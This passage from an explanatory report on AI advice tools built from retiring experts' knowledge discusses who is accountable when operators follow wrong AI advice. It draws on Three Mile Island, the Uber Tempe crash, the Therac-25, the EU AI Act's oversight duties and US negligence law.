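Managers may see less need to train successors once experts' knowledge has been recorded, and sensible management rules can encourage this. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's scoring, an expert about to leave with critical, undocumented knowledge scores the maximum of 25, and a successor should start shadowing them at once. After interviewers document that knowledge, a manager could reasonably lower the position factor from 5 to 3, which reduces the score to 15 and makes the shadowing no longer urgent. But the interviews may have left out some of what the expert knows, such as how a failing compressor sounds, even if they recorded the tie switch.

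The tool's early results can reinforce the mistake of letting it replace training. A recruit with access to the stored knowledge may soon produce work as good as a veteran's, so supervisors don't notice what the recruit can't do alone until the tool is unavailable or wrong. Interviewing experts to capture their knowledge also takes time they could spend teaching, and it gives managers a growing count of stored items to report. By one account, Campbell Soup built its expert system instead of training apprentices.

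The knowledge store still depends on people who know the work, because somebody has to notice when an item no longer matches the equipment. A knowledge owner who has only read the items is badly placed to do that. Managers could keep an expert's position factor at 5 until at least one other person has passed an unaided test of the same knowledge, no matter how much of it is on file.

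## Who is accountable when something goes wrong

Even if an organisation trains successors and names an owner for every stored item, it can still have an accident in which somebody followed an AI tool's wrong advice. Investigators, lawyers and colleagues will all ask who is accountable, but they may mean different things by the question.

### Explaining, paying and taking the blame

*Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a proposal for managing changes of control between people and AI, separates the duty to explain a decision from liability, or exposure to penalties. Legal liability can lead to compensation, a fine or a criminal conviction. Blame is the judgement by colleagues, managers or the public that a person did wrong, and it can fall on someone who broke no law and never had a hearing.

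After an accident, an operator may have to explain what she saw on her screen, her employer may have to compensate an injured worker, and a newspaper may blame the retired expert whose advice she followed. If managers treat explanation, compensation and blame as the same thing, operators will expect blame whenever they explain a mistake. They will then report fewer mistakes, and the plant will learn less about how its AI tool fails.

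### A test of fair accountability

A person can fairly answer for an outcome only if she had enough information, time, skill and authority to change it. These conditions are close to what Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs to intervene. The one exception is an operator who lacks skill or information by her own choice, because she skipped her training or switched off a display. People who could not have changed the outcome may still have a duty to explain it, because they may be the only ones who saw what happened.

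The table applies the test to the five supervision arrangements, using the feeder 7 switching sequence that left out the check on tie switch 14.

| Arrangement | What the operator could do about the error | Who can fairly answer for it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reject the sequence, if she has time to check it and can find out about the switch | The operator, if she had that time and the stored item was in front of her; otherwise the managers who set the workload | What the tool displayed, when she opened and approved it, and how many cases were waiting |
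| Veto | Stop the sequence, but only until the countdown ends | Whoever chose the countdown, unless she saw the mistake and let it pass | Start and end of the countdown, and her other tasks at the time |
| Delegation | Nothing, because she never sees a routine case | Whoever approved the sorting rule | The rule in force, the data behind each classification, and who approved the rule |
| Arbitration | Write her own sequence, which the supervisor compares with the tool's | The operator for her sequence, and the supervisor for the choice if he could check the switch | Both sequences as first written, the supervisor's reason, and what happened afterwards |
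| Back-checking | Control the sequence from start to finish | The operator for her sequence and any alert she dismissed; the engineer in charge of the tool for gaps in its records | Her first version, every alert and her response, and the tool's records as they stood that night |

Veto fails the test most clearly because it gives the operator too little time to check. In the cooperative's invented figures, checking a sequence takes six minutes but the countdown lasts 60 seconds, so even an operator with nothing else to do could check only about a sixth of it. Approval can fail in the same way on a busy night. If 30 sequences arrive in two hours, she has only four minutes to check each one.

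Incomplete records can make an operator look careless. A log that shows only that she approved a sequence in 40 seconds counts against her, but if it also shows that 25 cases were waiting, it points to a staffing problem. *Human–AI Handovers* proposes a "Reversal Register", a log of who held authority at each moment, what triggered any change, what explanation the person received and what they did next. The proposal is theoretical and has not yet been trialled. A control room that adopts it should also record the number of cases waiting.

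### The moral crumple zone

When an accident has many causes, people tend to look first at whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. This protects the system at the operator's expense, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

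One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Somebody had also left valves on the backup supply closed after a routine test two days earlier. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

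Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they judged it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. The operators therefore had the authority to change the outcome but were working from wrong information, while the managers had better information and more authority. Even so, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish relies mostly on press coverage and official reports, which show who was blamed but provide little evidence about legal liability.

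### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver was streaming a television programme.

Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. They charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board had named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber's safety assessments, its supervision of the drivers and its lack of measures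 to keep them attentive.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge" who absorbed the consequences of a flawed design. Htin argues that when people only have to watch a mostly reliable system, their attention drifts to other things.

Responsibility is less clear here than at Three Mile Island. The driver could see the road and was free to brake, and nobody made her watch a programme, so it is fair to hold her accountable for that. But Uber chose to rely on one person to monitor a system that rarely required intervention. She had no power over that choice and the least control over the design, yet she received the only criminal penalty.

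### Does a named person take more care?

Defenders of personal responsibility have a good reply to Elish and Htin. If nobody in particular has to answer for a result, everyone may assume that somebody else is checking. A person who may face a penalty also has a reason to stay careful.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of spreading responsibility too thinly. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died. Its designers had replaced physical safety locks with software, and the operators had no signal that the machine was unsafe. According to *Human–AI Handovers*, hardware engineers, programmers, hospital administrators and regulators all had some part, but none was clearly responsible for how the machine and its operators divided the work.

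The threat of punishment can improve only what a person is able to change. It might have kept the Uber driver's eyes on the road for longer, but it would not have helped the operators at Three Mile Island work out how much water they had. It can also push people towards whichever decision is easier to defend, though sometimes they can be blamed for either one. Htin describes social workers who use risk-scoring software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

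Fear of blame might lead a checker to catch more of a tool's errors but also to override more of its correct outputs. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a checker catches 60% of them and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. She then becomes personally liable for every error she misses, and as a result catches 70% of the errors but overrides 2% of the correct outputs. Her misses fall from 8 to 6, while her wrong overrides rise from about 10 to about 20. This is an improvement if a miss can kill somebody and an override only delays a crew, but not if both do similar harm.

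Organisations can get most of the benefit of naming accountable people, and avoid much of the unfairness, by naming someone to answer for each thing that a person can change. At the cooperative, the operator would answer for the sequences she writes, the engineer for the sorting rule, and a senior manager for the workload. If the cooperative named only the operator, the engineer and the manager would have less reason to remove the danger, even though they are best able to do it.

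### Advice that a plant change made wrong

Suppose a power plant interviewed a veteran operator before she retired. She correctly advised operators to wait two minutes when the pressure at pump B dips during start-up, because a slow valve causes the dip and the pressure recovers by itself. The plant stored the advice under the pump's ID number and made an engineer its knowledge owner.

Eight months later the plant replaced the slow valve with a fast one, so a pressure dip now meant that the pump was running dry. The plant's software was supposed to list every stored item that needed rechecking, but it searched by the valve's ID number and missed the advice to wait two minutes when the pressure dipped. A new operator saw a dip, asked the AI tool what to do, and got that advice. The pump overheated, a seal failed, and hot water scalded a maintenance worker.

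**The operator** has to explain what she saw and did. She had the authority to stop the pump, but she did not know about the new valve. The plant had given her the tool because she lacked the veteran's experience. If the tool's answer looked current, it would be unfair to blame her for following it. That would change if the tool had marked the item as expired, or if the official procedure required her to stop the pump. Even then, it would matter whether her supervisors had encouraged crews to rely on the tool.

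**The knowledge owner**, an engineer, was responsible for keeping the item correct, but could not do so without hearing about the valve and having enough time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 400 items once a year takes 100 hours. If managers allowed 30 hours, the engineer could review only 120 items, and the other 280 would go unchecked even though each had a named owner.

**The employer** had the most power to prevent the accident. It decided how to label the items, who would hear about plant changes, how many hours the owner had, and whether a newcomer could act on the tool's advice alone. It will normally also bear much of the cost. In the United States, an injured employee can usually claim workers' compensation from the employer without proving fault, but in exchange cannot usually sue it for negligence. The injured worker's lawyer may therefore seek damages from the vendor.

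**The vendor** could not have known about the new valve, but it can be held accountable for how its software handled the item. If the stored text gave the slow valve as the reason to wait and the tool displayed only the instruction, the software left out the words that might have warned the operator. The vendor's contract may require customers to verify every answer. That clause can determine which company pays, but it does not give a newcomer a way to verify the advice.

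**The retired expert** knew nothing about the change and had no authority over the plant. She could fairly be blamed only if she had knowingly given bad advice. The recording of her interview protects her because it shows that she mentioned the valve.

The employer is mostly accountable in this case, and the vendor is partly accountable if its tool left out the reason for the advice. The plant could have prevented the accident by labelling the item with every piece of equipment the advice depended on. Neither the operator nor the retired expert could have done this.

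### What European law requires, and from when

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also places its duties mostly on organisations. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. A plant that builds its own tool may be both. The strictest rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* web page gives the current rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems.

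The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must make sure that any input data they control is relevant. In the pump case, the plant controlled the stored items, so a regulator could argue that leaving outdated advice among them broke this rule.

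Together, the two articles cover information, skill and authority, but neither mentions time. A regulator might read a time requirement into the word "effectively" or into the duty to support overseers, but the text does not clearly rule out a 60-second veto. The articles also do not make the overseer personally liable or specify who compensates an injured worker.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They were originally due to apply to the grid from 2 August 2026.

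| Where the organisation uses the AI system | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of certain regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Equivalent requirements under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Aviation | No fixed date; the EU must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules |

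Even after these dates, the rules will cover a type of system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that buys an advice tool in early 2027 and barely changes it could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years. Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

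An advice tool for a control room is high-risk only if it counts as a safety component. The 2026 amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. So if a wrong answer could lead a crew to touch a live line, the vendor cannot avoid the rules by calling its product an assistant. The rules are less clear about a tool whose wrong answer a competent operator should have caught.

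Compensation comes under other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Htin, if a system is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty showing how it caused the harm, the court must presume that it did. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs.

### Judging oversight in American courts

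The United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind, so injured people would rely heavily on the law of negligence, which asks whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. Courts often use the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

The formula gives different answers for the plant and the operator in the pump case. Suppose that rechecking every item about pump B would have cost the plant $200, and that outdated advice had a 1 in 500 chance of causing an injury valued at $1 million. The expected loss is $2,000, so the plant was negligent. Whether the operator was negligent depends on what she could have known. Stopping the pump would have cost $10,000 in lost output. The tool's advice was that the dip was harmless, so she might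 reasonably have put the chance of injury at 1 in 10,000. That is an expected loss of $100, so waiting was reasonable. If she had known that the pump was running dry, the chance might have been 1 in 20 and the expected loss $50,000, and waiting would have been negligent.

Htin argues that the formula works badly for AI. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns that doctors cannot see, doctors cannot check it however hard they try, so the burden B has no sensible value. Courts may then infer from the accident that somebody must have been careless. Htin wants to replace this vague burden with duties that a court can verify.

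Organisations that deploy AI would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities and train people for the tool's failures as well as its normal use. Courts would distinguish real oversight from "warm body" roles in which the person has no influence. For example, they could ask whether the system makes people do some of the work themselves first, as when a judge has to write down reasons before seeing a risk score. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risk. Developers and deployers would also report failures to a shared database, and other companies could no longer call a recorded failure unforeseeable.

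These are one lawyer's proposals, although Texas already protects developers who follow such standards from some liability. The proposals on training and on deciding first fit the experiments reasonably well. Htin would also treat it as a breach of duty to use an opaque tool in high-stakes work without displaying its uncertainty and the data it relied on. The evidence for this is weaker, because the percentage on the screen in the Ohio State experiment misled nurses whenever it was wrong, and explanations have had mixed results. Proof that a developer followed a standard is also weak evidence that operators could catch the tool's errors. A plant could give a court much better evidence of adequate oversight if it had inserted known errors into its tool's output and recorded how many its crews caught.

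### What experts can ask for in return

Experts should settle the terms of an interview before it starts. In Cervera's proposal for the energy industry, experts give written consent that states what knowledge the company will record, how the company will use it, who can query it and for how long. Taking part is voluntary, and experts can withdraw. Imitating an expert's voice requires separate consent. Employees may still find it hard to refuse a manager, so the request should preferably come from a union representative or someone else outside the chain of command.

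Ownership of the recorded knowledge is less settled. Cervera recommends a licensing agreement that says whether the employer owns it as ordinary work product, the expert licenses it to the employer, or they own it jointly. The difference matters if the employer sells the plant, or if a vendor wants to use the interviews in a product for other plants. Under a licence, the expert could let the plant's new owner use the interviews but refuse the vendor.

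Cervera would also let experts have everything derived from their contributions deleted, which is much easier with retrieval than with a model trained on the interviews. But if the veteran at the Midwestern cooperative had the item about the backfeed path deleted, and nobody had corrected the map, the next crew would be at risk. Deletion would also remove the recording that protects an expert like the one in the pump case. Under the agreement, confirmed facts about equipment could move permanently into the official records, while the expert could have the voice, video and personal remarks deleted after an agreed period.

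Cervera does not discuss pay. Paying experts for each item would be a mistake, because an expert could split one piece of advice into five, each needing 15 minutes of review every year. Paying for time is safer, and the employer could add a bonus when a successor passes an unaided test, so that the expert is also rewarded for teaching. An expert who takes calls after retiring should have a consultancy contract in which the plant agrees to cover any legal claims that arise from honest advice.

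Some experts will reasonably fear that they are training their own replacement. The prospect may matter less to someone about to retire than to colleagues with 15 years left to work. An expert who distrusts the project can leave things out, and nobody may notice until the missing knowledge is needed. If employers promise not to replace people, they can make the promise more believable by publishing each year how many staff can do the work without the tool and agreeing what will happen if that number falls.

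Experts also need protection for what they admit. The veteran who says she silences an unreliable alarm is describing both a useful workaround and a breach of procedure. If managers can use the interview to discipline her, she will probably leave the workaround out. The agreement should bar that use, except in cases of deliberate or reckless harm.

### What nobody has tested

Researchers have tested AI tools far more than they have tested ways of handling accountability for the tools' mistakes. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports on AI agents and similar systems. AI agents carry out several steps towards a goal and adjust to what they find. Only 13 of the reports clearly described such behaviour, and only two of those evaluated it in live work with nurses. The review found no study that compared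 ways of assigning accountability, and none that evaluated how an organisation responded to an AI error or whether a harmed patient obtained redress.

The two live systems show why such studies are needed. In an outpatient trial that analysed 2,164 patients, one group spoke mainly to a chatbot that called in a nurse when it detected its own uncertainty. It failed to flag six of the 40 answers that researchers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. This is a form of delegation, and a nurse cannot fairly be held accountable for a reply she was never alerted to. The other system phoned patients before medical procedures, and a registered nurse had to review and sign off each of its 1,606 calls. Each call can therefore be traced to a nurse, but El Arab and colleagues point out that having a professional at the end of a process does not prove that the review was informed, timely or independent.

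The review covers only English-language journal articles connected with nursing, so such tests may exist in other fields. The gap it found is also only in published research. Hospitals have procedures for investigating errors, even if nobody has studied how well they work for AI.

A plant could start with a small exercise, inventing an accident like the one at pump B and giving a few staff only the records its systems keep. They would have one day to find out what advice the operator saw, how old it was, who had approved it, how much time she had, and whom the injured worker should ask for compensation. If they could not answer a question, the plant should start keeping the missing record before it has a real accident.
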